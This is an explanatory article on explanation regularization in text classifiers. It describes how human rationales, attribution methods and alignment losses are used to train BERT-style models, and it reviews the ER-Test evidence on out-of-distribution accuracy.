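# Explanation regularization and out-of-distribution generalization in text classifiers

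## What is explanation regularization, and why might it help on unfamiliar data?

Explanation regularization (ER) is a method of training text classifiers, which are programs that assign a text one of a fixed set of labels. Ordinary training gives a classifier texts with their correct labels and adjusts it until its predictions match. In ER, people also mark the words in a text that justify its label, and training penalises the classifier when the words that influenced its prediction differ from the marked ones. The hope is that the classifier will make fewer mistakes on texts that differ from its training data.

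### From film reviews to restaurant reviews

Suppose someone trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then uses it on restaurant reviews. The task is still to tell praise from complaint, but much of the vocabulary is different. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this setup among others, training on IMDb film reviews and testing on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

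Most classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained encoder such as BERT, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. The encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token that reflects the token's context. A small extra layer turns the encoder's output into a probability for each label. Fine-tuning means training this network further on labelled examples of the task. These networks are small by present standards, but researchers still study them. For example, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, fine-tuned four models with 110 to 160 million adjustable parameters each.

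Fine-tuning rewards a classifier for using any cue that predicts the label in the training reviews, even if the cue has nothing to do with sentiment. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of the name "Spielberg", which expresses no opinion but predicts a positive label because many of the director's films got good reviews. Such a cue, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut, or spurious correlation. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, mention "performances", which a classifier may come to treat as a sign of praise because it often appears in favourable film reviews. That association would probably be of little help in classifying restaurant reviews.

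*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) shows how a spurious correlation can mislead a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight. In the training data, "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. The classifier gave "good" a weight of 0.231 and "movie", a neutral noun, a weight of −0.236. It labelled the sentence "Really good movie" negative because the weight on "movie" cancelled the weight on "good", the word that should have decided the label.

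Some doubtful cues are harder to judge than a director's name. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that the presence of "love" in an IMDb review goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label. The word often expresses approval, but not in "I wanted to love this film". Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, suggest calling a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. To measure how much classifiers depend on such features, they had crowd workers reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. A recurrent network (an older kind of language model) trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell less on the same test, so ER may have less to correct in a pretrained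 encoder than in older models.

Test data from the same source as the training data, such as more film reviews from the same site, are in-distribution (ID). Test data that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD). The restaurant reviews are OOD, and so are the edited film reviews, which are still about films but break the link between sentiment and the other features that usually accompany it.

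### Rationales and attributions

A human rationale is the set of words in a text that a person marked as the reason for its label. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it. Their sample rationales include "the romance was enchanting" for seeing a film and "don't go see this movie" against. Researchers usually store a rationale as a one for each marked word and a zero for every other word. If an annotator marks only "hate" in "I hate this movie", the rationale is 0, 1, 0, 0.

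Some rationales are derived indirectly. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used collection of film-review snippets, came with sentiment ratings for individual phrases, and researchers later converted those ratings into marked words. Nobody had asked the raters to justify a label for the whole snippet. In one snippet that Kamp and colleagues discuss, the rationale is "the greatest family-oriented".

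An attribution gives each token a score for how strongly it influenced the classifier's prediction. Some attribution methods use the network's attention weights, which govern how much each token contributes when the network combines information across the text. Others calculate how much the output would move if the input changed slightly. Suppose a method gives the four words of "I hate this movie" the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. According to these scores, the classifier got the right answer, negative, mainly from "movie". ER adds an explanation loss to the training objective, which measures the disagreement between these scores and the target 0, 1, 0, 0, where only "hate" is marked. Training tries to reduce this loss. The attribution method used to compute the loss is called guided, and all other methods are non-guided. Experiments compare the ER model with the unregularized model, which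 is the same classifier trained on labels alone.

An attribution can be good in two unrelated ways, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue should be kept separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing the attribution looks to people, which in ER means how well it agrees with the human rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. If the classifier actually bases its answer on "movie", an attribution that puts 0.6 on "movie" is faithful but implausible, while one that puts 0.9 on "hate" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would be right to trust the answers with the more convincing highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached any decision.

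People can judge whether an attribution is plausible by looking at it, but not whether it is faithful, because they do not know what the model did. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. In one test, called erasure, they delete the words with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes. But the remaining text is often ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data, and as Kamp and colleagues point out, models can behave erratically on it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

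The explanation loss measures plausibility but not faithfulness, and most of the later dispute about ER stems from this.

### The hypothesis as three claims

Marked words might help because a label on a review of several hundred words doesn't show which words were responsible for it. Many sets of cues may fit the training labels about equally well, such as "enchanting" and "tedious" or "Spielberg" and "movie". A rationale gives a reason to prefer some of these cues. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) hope that this will push the model towards solving the task by something like human reasoning.

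Spelled out, the hypothesis contains three claims:

1. Adding the explanation loss changes the classifier's attributions, so that marked words score higher.
2. When the attributions change in this way, the classifier has come to rely more on the marked words.
3. A classifier that relies more on the marked words does better on new kinds of data.

Each claim can be false while the other two are true.

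Whether the attributions change depends partly on how heavily training weights the explanation loss relative to the ordinary loss for wrong labels. With too little weight, the penalty may have no effect. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) found in *Right for the Right Reasons* that a large enough penalty outweighed the label loss so heavily that their classifier did no better than guessing.

Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, question whether that condition holds. They argue that a change in the guided attribution is necessary for the hypothesis but not sufficient, because training acts on that attribution directly and might alter the scores without altering the decision. For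 example, by the time a text reaches the top layer of an encoder, the lower layers have already mixed information from the surrounding words into the numbers computed for "hate". High top-layer attention to "hate" is therefore compatible with a decision that depends on "movie". Top-layer attention is a local attribution, meaning that it is computed from a single layer. Global attributions trace influence through all or most of the layers, so they should be harder to change without changing the decision. Ferreira and colleagues therefore ask whether non-guided attributions change as well.

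Even if the classifier does rely on the marked words, it may do badly on restaurant reviews, because a rationale records why one film review deserved its label, and that reason may not apply to restaurants. For example, one of the sample rationales that Zaidan and colleagues showed to annotators praises a martial artist's "flashy kicks and punches". A word can even support the opposite label in the new domain. "Slow" counts against a thriller but in favour of slow-cooked lamb. The marked words are not always enough on their own, since an unmarked "not" or "supposed to be" can reverse a phrase's meaning. Zaidan and colleagues also found a few cases where annotators disagreed, with one marking a passage as a reason for a positive label and another marking part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one. These passages mixed praise with criticism, as in a remark that a film came together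 despite its numerous flaws.

### Why ID accuracy cannot test the hypothesis

Training one classifier with rationales and one without, then comparing them on held-out film reviews, cannot show whether rationales help on unfamiliar data. Wang and Culotta explain that in-distribution (ID) test data normally contains the same shortcuts as the training data, so a classifier that relies on them still gets the right answers.

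In a hypothetical test set, 100 reviews mention Spielberg and 90 of them are positive. A classifier that labels all 100 positive is 90% accurate on them, which may be as good as a classifier that relies on the sentiment expressed in the text. If Spielberg then makes a bad film and 90 of the next 100 reviews are negative, the shortcut is only 10% accurate, and the earlier test would not have revealed the problem.

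So equal ID accuracy with and without rationales is no evidence against ER, because the two classifiers may get the same reviews right in different ways. ER could even lower ID accuracy while working as intended, since it would stop the classifier from using a cue that helps on film reviews. A rise in ID accuracy would show that the rationales helped on film reviews, but not whether they would help on restaurant reviews.

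OOD accuracy is the right measure of whether ER helps on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show why ER helps. The added loss could improve OOD accuracy for reasons unrelated to the marked words, for instance by reducing overfitting, and accuracy alone would not reveal this. Testing the claim that ER changes which words the model relies on requires measuring that reliance, which is difficult because explanations may not faithfully reflect how the model makes its predictions.

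### Two origins

Zaidan and colleagues wanted to learn from fewer labelled examples and were not concerned with unfamiliar data. They thought that an annotator who has already read a review to label it could mark the reasons for the label, called rationales, with modest extra effort. Three of their four annotators took roughly twice as long to mark both labels and rationales as to mark labels alone.

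Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. From each training review they made contrast examples, copies with one marked phrase deleted. If *x* is a positive review, *v* its copy and *w* the list of weights, they required

*w · x − w · v ≥ μ*

where *μ* is a margin chosen in advance. In words, the classifier must be less sure of a positive label once the evidence is gone. For a negative review the sign is reversed, and the method tolerates violations at a price. One of the authors marked 1,800 film reviews, with 8 or 9 phrases in a typical review. With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% on 200 held-out reviews, and rationales for only half of the training reviews already gave 91.7%.

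That is a substantial gain, but it is an ID result because the held-out reviews came from the same archive as the training reviews. The linear model also suited the method. In a linear classifier, the difference between the two scores is the weight of whatever the deletion removed, so the constraint acts directly on the model's reliance on that text, without a separate attribution that could stop matching it. Another comparison suggests that rationales don't contain all the evidence. Deleting the marked phrases from the training reviews made an ordinary support vector machine perform worse, and training it on only the marked phrases made it perform worse still.

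Ross and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, aiming to help them when conditions differ from those in training. Their attribution was the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each input feature changes. They added a loss that penalised large gradients on features annotated as ones that should be irrelevant. They preferred this to requiring large gradients on the relevant features, because a confident model can have small gradients even on the features it uses.

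Their clearest test used images of handwritten digits. A small network trained on the standard images reached 96% test accuracy. The researchers then added a grey square to a corner of each image, with a shade that depended on the digit during training but not at test time. Training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When they penalised gradients on the squares, test accuracy returned to about its original level. In another experiment, they added irrelevant flower measurements to medical data. For networks trained without the penalty, removing these measurements from the test set cut average accuracy from 92% to 81%. Networks trained with the penalty did almost equally well with and without them.

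Developers usually choose the weight of a penalty by accuracy on a validation set held back from the training data. These experiments also showed that this can lead them to the wrong weight if the validation set contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead advise raising the weight until the label loss and the explanation loss are of similar size.

The digit experiment is good evidence that penalising attributions can remove a shortcut and restore accuracy under a shift, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. Ross and colleagues had planted the shortcut themselves, so their annotations covered it exactly, and the shift broke only that cue. Film reviews come with no comparable annotations marking which words are irrelevant. The researchers used the study's one text collection, messages from two internet discussion groups on religion, to compare attribution methods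 and look for alternative classifiers, but they did not train on it with human rationales.

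## How is a classifier trained to match human rationales?

An ER classifier is trained like an ordinary one, through many small adjustments to its parameters, but each adjustment also depends on the human rationale. Suppose the training data include the sentence "The plot is dull" with the label negative, and an annotator has marked only "dull", so the rationale is (0, 0, 0, 1). One training step on this sentence goes as follows.

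1. In the forward pass, the encoder processes the text layer by layer, and a final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. Suppose "negative" gets 0.7.
2. The label loss measures how far this is from certainty about the correct label. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. Here it is −ln 0.7, or 0.36.
3. An attribution method scores the influence of each word. Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.
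4. The explanation loss compares these scores with the rationale. If it is the average size of the four differences, it comes to 0.40.
5. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, where the number λ sets the weight of the explanation loss.
6. In the update, an optimiser calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the total, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

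The weighted sum in the fifth step is

*L = L_task + λ · L_ER*

where *L_task* is the label loss and *L_ER* the explanation loss. With λ = 1 the total in the example is 0.76. With λ = 0 the explanation loss drops out, which leaves the unregularized model.

Each update uses a batch of texts, and training makes several passes through the whole dataset. ER-Test, the set of experiments by Joshi and colleagues, used batches of 32 texts and at most 25 passes. Training stopped early if the total loss on held-back development data did not improve for 10 passes in a row. The trained classifier needs no rationales, because it computes a label from the text alone.

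Training adjusts the same parameters to reduce both losses, so the losses can conflict. An update that raises the score of "dull" may also lower the probability of "negative". The way the attribution method calculates the scores determines which parameter changes reduce the explanation loss.

### Attribution methods used for guidance

A guided attribution method must be differentiable, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, because the optimiser has to calculate how each parameter affects the scores. The method must also be fast and use little memory, since it runs on every text at every training step. Methods that repeatedly alter the text and rerun the classifier need a lot of computation, and ER-Test leaves them out.

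The simplest choice is top-layer attention. In each layer of an encoder, every token receives a new vector based on a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The attention weights are the weights in this average. They are never negative and they sum to one. A layer calculates several such averages in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. BERT also adds a special classification token, CLS, at the start of every text, and the final layer predicts the label from this token's vector. Top-layer attention is therefore the weight that the classification token gives to each word in the last layer, averaged over the heads:

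*a_t = (1/H) · Σ_h A_h(CLS, t)*

Here *H* is the number of heads and *A_h(CLS, t)* is the weight from the classification token to token *t* in head *h*.

Researchers do not agree on which weights to supervise. Herrewijnen and colleagues list studies that supervised all heads in all layers, some heads in each layer, or only the last layer. One of these studies, by Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, obtained its largest accuracy gains from supervising three heads. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried supervising three heads, but this did not significantly change their results.

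Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Each layer adds a token's old vector to the new information, so the token keeps some of its earlier content. To allow for this, rollout averages each layer's matrix of attention weights, *A*, with the identity matrix, *I*, which represents every token keeping its own content:

*A_R = 0.5A + 0.5I*

It then multiplies these matrices together across the layers and reads off the classification token's row.

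Suppose an encoder has two layers, and the text consists of the classification token, "plot" and "dull". In the top layer, the classification token gives "plot" a weight of 0.2 and "dull" a weight of 0.8, and these weights are the words' top-layer attention scores. In the layer below, "dull" attends to "plot" with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, "plot" attends only to itself, and the classification token attends equally to the two words. Rollout gives "plot" a score of 0.345 and "dull" a score of 0.405, with the remaining 0.25 on the classification token. The gap narrows mainly because much of the information at the position of "dull" came from "plot".

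With top-layer attention, the explanation loss affects the lower layers through the vectors they supply, from which the top layer calculates its attention weights. Rollout also lets the loss act directly on the lower layers' attention weights, and Ferreira and colleagues derive the extra term this adds to the gradient.

Input×gradient does not use attention weights. It multiplies each word's input vector by the input gradient, the attribution that Ross and colleagues used:

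*s_t = x_t · ∂f_y/∂x_t*

Here *x_t* is the input vector of token *t*, and *f_y* is the network's output for label *y* before it is converted into a probability. If the vector for "dull" were (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.1), the score would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Scores can be negative, unlike attention weights. During ER training, Joshi and colleagues calculate the scores for the correct label, even when the classifier predicts another.

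Training on these scores requires second derivatives because each score already contains a derivative of the output with respect to the input. To update a parameter *θ*, the optimiser must differentiate the score again with respect to *θ*, which produces terms of the form ∂²*f_y*/∂*θ*∂*x_t*. Software can calculate the effect of these terms without writing out the full table of second derivatives, but it still has to differentiate through the first gradient calculation. Joshi and colleagues chose input×gradient because it needs only one backward pass per text to produce the scores, while other gradient methods need several and therefore take more computation.

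Another approach is to train a second model, or a second output of the same model, to produce the scores. ER-Test uses UNIREX, a framework of this kind by Chan and colleagues. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) describes UNIREX's two designs. The classifier and the extractor, which scores the words, can either have separate encoders or share one. Sharing an encoder gives the extractor more access to the information behind the prediction.

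UNIREX can train its extractor to be faithful as well as plausible, but Joshi and colleagues left out the faithfulness objective because of the computation it requires. Without that objective, little connects the extractor's scores to the reasons for the classifier's prediction. If the extractor and classifier had separate encoders, there would be no connection at all, and the explanation loss would change only the extractor. With a shared encoder, the loss can still influence the classifier by changing the vectors that both use. Ferreira and colleagues classify UNIREX as multi-task learning, in which one system learns two related tasks, and use the name ER only for training that acts on an attribution of the classifier itself.

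### Six measures of disagreement

ER-Test compares six alignment criteria, which are formulas that compute an explanation loss from scores and a rationale. In the table, *a* is a word's score and *r* is its entry in the rationale. The last two columns give each formula's loss for "The plot is dull", first with the scores used above and then with (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6), where "dull" has the highest score.

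| Criterion | Calculation | Scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | Scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | average size of *a − r* | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Squared error | average of (*a − r*)² | 0.215 | 0.055 |
| Huber loss | half the squared error for small errors, linear for large ones | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| Cross-entropy | average of −*r* ln *a* | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| KL divergence | average of *r* ln(*r/a*) | 0.402 | 0.128 |
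| Order loss | squared shortfall of each marked word against the highest-scoring unmarked word | 0.11 | 0 |

With the first set of scores, the differences from the rationale are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.40, and the average of their squares is 0.215. Squaring gives the largest difference more influence, so "dull" accounts for half of the absolute error but about three quarters of the squared error.

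Huber loss combines squared and absolute error. In ER-Test's definition, it equals half the squared error when the absolute error is below a threshold *δ*, and *δ* times (absolute error − *δ*/2) otherwise. Joshi and colleagues use the default threshold of 1. We can infer from these definitions, though it is not a finding of theirs, that this threshold never makes a difference if all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the rationale contains only zeros and ones. No word can then be wrong by more than 1, so the average error cannot exceed 1. When it equals 1, both parts of the definition give 0.5. Huber loss is therefore always half the squared error, and using it with λ = 1 is the same as using squared error with λ = 0.5. Any difference in accuracy between the two losses must come from this change of weight or from chance variation between training runs.

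The printed formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, also give the same values. Both give −ln *a* for a marked word, where *r* is 1, and zero for an unmarked word. Yet the reported results for the two losses differ, by more than five points in one comparison, so the code probably did not compute exactly what the formulas describe. Cross-entropy for yes-or-no targets normally has a second term that penalises high scores on unmarked words. Without it, a method whose scores need not sum to one could reach zero loss by giving every word a score of 1.

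Order loss, which Joshi and colleagues take from Huang and colleagues, compares only the ranking of words. For each marked word it calculates

*(min(a / m − 1, 0))²*

where *m* is the highest score of any unmarked word, and it adds up the results. With the first set of scores, "dull" has 0.2 and the highest unmarked word has 0.3, so the loss is (0.2/0.3 − 1)², or 0.11. With the second set, "dull" has 0.6 and its nearest rival 0.2. The loss is then zero, although the absolute error is still 0.20.

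This leniency can help if annotators have marked some words by mistake, since a wrongly marked word only has to score higher than the unmarked words, not close to 1. But the order loss falls to zero even when a marked word leads only narrowly. At (0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.28), it is zero, while the absolute error is 0.36.

The example uses raw attention weights, but in ER-Test, Joshi and colleagues first multiply each score by 100 and pass it through the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Without the multiplication, an input×gradient score of 0.02 would become 0.505, barely above the 0.5 that represents no influence. With the multiplication, it becomes 0.88, and a score of −0.02 becomes 0.12. This procedure would suit attention weights poorly because they are never negative, so no word could score below 0.5, and a weight of only 0.05 would become 0.99.

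### Turning marked words into attention targets

The studies that followed ER-Test changed the rationales so that attention weights could match them. Attention weights sum to one, but a rationale sums to the number of marked words. If an annotator marks "plot" and "dull" in a four-word sentence, the rationale is (0, 1, 0, 1), which sums to two, so no set of attention weights can match it.

Ferreira and colleagues divide each entry by the number of marked words, which gives a target of (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). They do this for top-layer attention and rollout but keep the original zeros and ones for input×gradient. Herrewijnen and colleagues instead apply the softmax function, which replaces each entry *r* with *e^r* and divides by the total. This turns (0, 0, 0, 1) into roughly (0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.475). (They report that Ferreira and colleagues used the softmax too, but Ferreira and colleagues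 describe division.)

Division puts all the target attention on marked words. The softmax also gives some to unmarked words, and a marked word's target is always about 2.7 times that of an unmarked word, however long the text. The IMDb reviews in the experiments by Herrewijnen and colleagues average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. For a review with these numbers, division gives each marked token a target of 0.030, whereas the softmax gives each marked token 0.005 and each unmarked token 0.0018. A classifier that matched the softmax target perfectly would therefore give only about 16% of its attention to marked words.

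Long texts also shrink the explanation loss. Attention weights sum to one across all the tokens, so in a long text the weights and the targets are small, and so are the differences between them. Suppose a classifier spreads its attention evenly over four words, one of them marked, and the target divides a total of one equally among the marked words. The mean absolute error is 0.375 and the mean squared error is 0.1875. If the text instead has 400 words, 100 of them marked, the disagreement is proportionally the same, but the mean absolute error is 100 times smaller and the mean squared error is 10,000 times smaller.

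Measurements by Herrewijnen and colleagues on an untrained BERT classifier partly support this. The squared error averaged 0.0000008 on the IMDb reviews and 0.00002 on Stanford Sentiment Treebank snippets, which average 22 tokens. The absolute error was almost the same on both, at 0.00072 and 0.00075, so length cannot be the only influence. Padding may be part of the reason, because programs often fill short texts to a fixed length with empty tokens, and averaging over these would reduce the loss on short texts too.

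### Choosing λ

A classifier guessing between two labels has a label loss of about 0.69. An explanation loss of 0.0000008 is negligible by comparison at λ = 1, so the trained model would be close to the unregularized one. The value of λ therefore has to be rescaled whenever the loss function or the dataset changes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues do this with a balance modifier, *b*. Before training, they measure both losses on an untrained model and divide the label loss by the explanation loss. The training objective then becomes

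*L = L_task + λ · b · L_ER*

At λ = 1 the two terms start out equal, and λ = 10 makes the explanation term ten times as large as the label loss at the start. This puts into a formula the earlier advice of Ross and colleagues to make the two losses similar in size. The modifiers for BERT show how much the scale can vary:

| Criterion | *b* on IMDb reviews | *b* on Stanford snippets |
|---|---|---|
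| Absolute error | 6,333 | 318 |
| Squared error | 54,185,485 | 1,474,452 |
| KL divergence | 749 | 747 |
| Order loss | 16.6 | 0.10 |

These figures are rough. For squared error on IMDb, the average test-set loss that Herrewijnen and colleagues report implies a modifier of about 900,000, far below 54 million. But with either modifier, an unscaled λ of 1 would make the explanation loss negligible.

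Even when the losses are balanced at the start, the weight of the explanation loss, λ, still has to be chosen. Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for the best λ between 0.1 and 100, with 20 trials for each combination of loss and dataset size. For squared error on IMDb, the best value fell from 61.4 with 100 training reviews to 0.1 with all 1,472. For KL divergence, it fell from 7.56 with 100 reviews to 0.28 with 500, then rose to 11.2 with the full set. Some of this variation may come from the small number of trials, since each search also covered the learning rate, the size of the optimiser's steps.

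Other studies searched λ less widely. Joshi and colleagues set it to 1 throughout, so the criteria they compared also differed in effective weight, most clearly squared error and Huber loss. Their sigmoid step prevents the extreme shrinkage seen with raw attention, but it doesn't make the losses equal in size. Ferreira and colleagues tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. In their experiments on the Stanford snippets, the explanation loss after training was 0.040 with top-layer attention and 0.432 with input×gradient, so a similar λ gave the two losses very different weights in the total.

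The studies that tuned λ chose it by performance on in-distribution development data, so Ross and colleagues' warning about shared shortcuts applies to them.

### ER compared with selecting words first

ER gives the classifier whole texts both during training and afterwards. The explanation loss discourages reliance on unmarked words but leaves them in the input. In select-predict pipelines, another family of methods, one component selects words from the text and a second predicts the label from those words alone. Human rationales can help train the selector, but as with ER, new texts need no annotation.

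For example, a pipeline might select only "love" from "I wanted to love this film". The second component would then not receive "wanted to", and would probably predict a positive label. An ER classifier might also give "love" too much weight, but it could still use the words around it.

Unlike ER, a pipeline guarantees that its prediction cannot depend on words that the second component never received. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini note that this guarantee covers sufficiency, meaning that the selected words are enough to produce the prediction, but not comprehensiveness, which would require the selection to include all the words that support the prediction. They add that pipelines tend to be less accurate, partly because they predict from incomplete texts and partly because selection is hard to train. Each word is either selected or left out, and a small change in its score usually leaves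 the selection unchanged, so training provides no information about which way to adjust the score.

REFER, their own method, falls between the two approaches. As in a pipeline, an extractor selects a fixed percentage of the words and the classifier makes its prediction from these, but the training objective also includes a label loss on the whole text, a loss for disagreement with human rationales, and penalties for selections that are insufficient or not comprehensive. Because each word is either selected or not, the extractor can't be trained with ordinary gradients, so they estimate a gradient by comparing the selections that slightly different scores would produce. A gain from REFER could therefore come from any of several changes to training, whereas ordinary ER differs from the unregularized model only in the explanation loss.

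## Does accuracy rise on new datasets when it stays flat on the original one?

In ER-Test, Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on short film-review snippets. Those trained with ER scored about the same on other snippets as a classifier trained on labels alone, but up to seven points higher on full-length film reviews. This is the pattern we would expect if a model relied less on shortcuts, and it is the main evidence for ER. They looked for it because most earlier studies had measured only ID accuracy or had added a few small OOD tests. The gains are large, but they come from only three training runs per model, and a later study with fifteen runs found much smaller gains.

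### The ER-Test comparison

All the models start from BigBird-Base, a pretrained encoder like BERT that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on labels alone and 18 with ER, one for each pairing of the three attribution methods (input×gradient, top-layer attention and UNIREX) with the six alignment criteria. They trained each model three times with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts, so the spread between seeds indicates how much a score depends on those choices.

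The sentiment models were trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review snippets. The OOD tests used Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a collection of full-length film reviews. Movies has the same subject as SST, but its texts are far longer, averaging 786 tokens in the version Ferreira and colleagues used.

The second task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is jogging" contradicts "A man is asleep on a bench", and an annotator might mark "asleep" and "jogging" as the rationale. The models were trained on e-SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs with human rationales. The OOD test set was MNLI, which covers a wider range of subjects and styles and includes speech as well as writing.

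The table gives accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for NLI, both averaged over the three seeds. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Attribution | Criterion | SST (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (ID) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Labels alone | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
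| Input×gradient | Squared error | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| Input×gradient | Absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input×gradient | Huber loss | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 79.0 | 54.0 |
| Input×gradient | Cross-entropy | 94.2 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 79.1 | 53.7 |
| Input×gradient | KL divergence | 94.6 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 73.7 | 46.6 |
| Input×gradient | Order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
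| Attention | Squared error | 94.7 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 48.6 |
| Attention | Absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Attention | Huber loss | 93.9 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 76.5 | 50.3 |
| Attention | Cross-entropy | 94.9 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 76.2 | 51.3 |
| Attention | KL divergence | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Attention | Order loss | 94.9 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 76.8 | 50.7 |
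| UNIREX | Squared error | 93.8 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 47.0 |
| UNIREX | Absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |
| UNIREX | Huber loss | 94.0 | 87.9 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 73.8 | 46.7 |
| UNIREX | Cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |
| UNIREX | KL divergence | 94.2 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 74.7 | 47.0 |
| UNIREX | Order loss | 94.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 72.9 | 44.4 |

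The SST results clearly show accuracy rising on new datasets while staying nearly flat on the original. Every ER model scores within a point of the unregularized model's 94.2 on SST, but OOD accuracy varies widely. Attention with absolute error scores 93.9 on SST, yet it gains 6.3 points on Movies, 2.7 on Yelp and 1.5 on Amazon. The choice of criterion hardly affects the attention models, and all six beat the unregularized model on all three OOD sets.

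Input×gradient is less dependable than attention on sentiment. With absolute error it does nearly as well as attention, but with order loss it falls below the unregularized model on every OOD set, by more than five points on Movies. On MNLI, however, input×gradient with order loss has the best score, 55.3 against 46.2 without ER, while the attention models gain only two to five points.

UNIREX mostly fails to improve on the model trained on labels alone. With cross-entropy it scores 74.7 on Movies, 15 points lower, and its e-SNLI scores are all lower as well. Joshi and colleagues suggest this may be because they did not train the UNIREX extractor to be faithful, but that does not explain why accuracy falls so far. The UNIREX row for absolute error may also be wrong. A second table in ER-Test gives this model 91.3 on Amazon and 93.3 on Yelp, and assigns the lower figures printed here to a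 model trained with a word list instead of human rationales. If the second table is right, UNIREX with absolute error beat the unregularized model on all three sentiment sets.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that absolute error is the best criterion for sentiment. They argue that a rationale of zeros and ones treats every marked word as equally important, which is unlikely to be true, so a strict criterion could make the model overconfident about single words, while order loss may be too easy to satisfy. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the formulas. For differences smaller than 1, absolute error is larger than squared error, and its gradient stays the same size however small the difference becomes, so it is stricter than squared error about small departures from the rationale. The ranking is also uncertain. With attention, the six criteria span less than a point on Yelp and two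 points on Movies, which is about as much as a single model's scores vary between seeds.

Picking the best of 18 models by their OOD results overstates what ER can deliver, because a developer would normally have only ID data to choose with. But choosing by ID development scores would have worked well here. For sentiment, attention with order loss has the highest development score, and it gains 0.7 points on Amazon, 1.8 on Yelp and 5.7 on Movies. For NLI, input×gradient with order loss has the highest development score and also does best on MNLI.

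### Contrast sets

A contrast set consists of test texts that people have edited slightly by hand, usually so that the correct label changes. A model that has learned to judge sentence pairs from a few telltale words may get the label wrong when "A big dog runs" becomes "A small dog runs". The main measure is consistency, the share of originals for which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. The edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues test for the same weakness.

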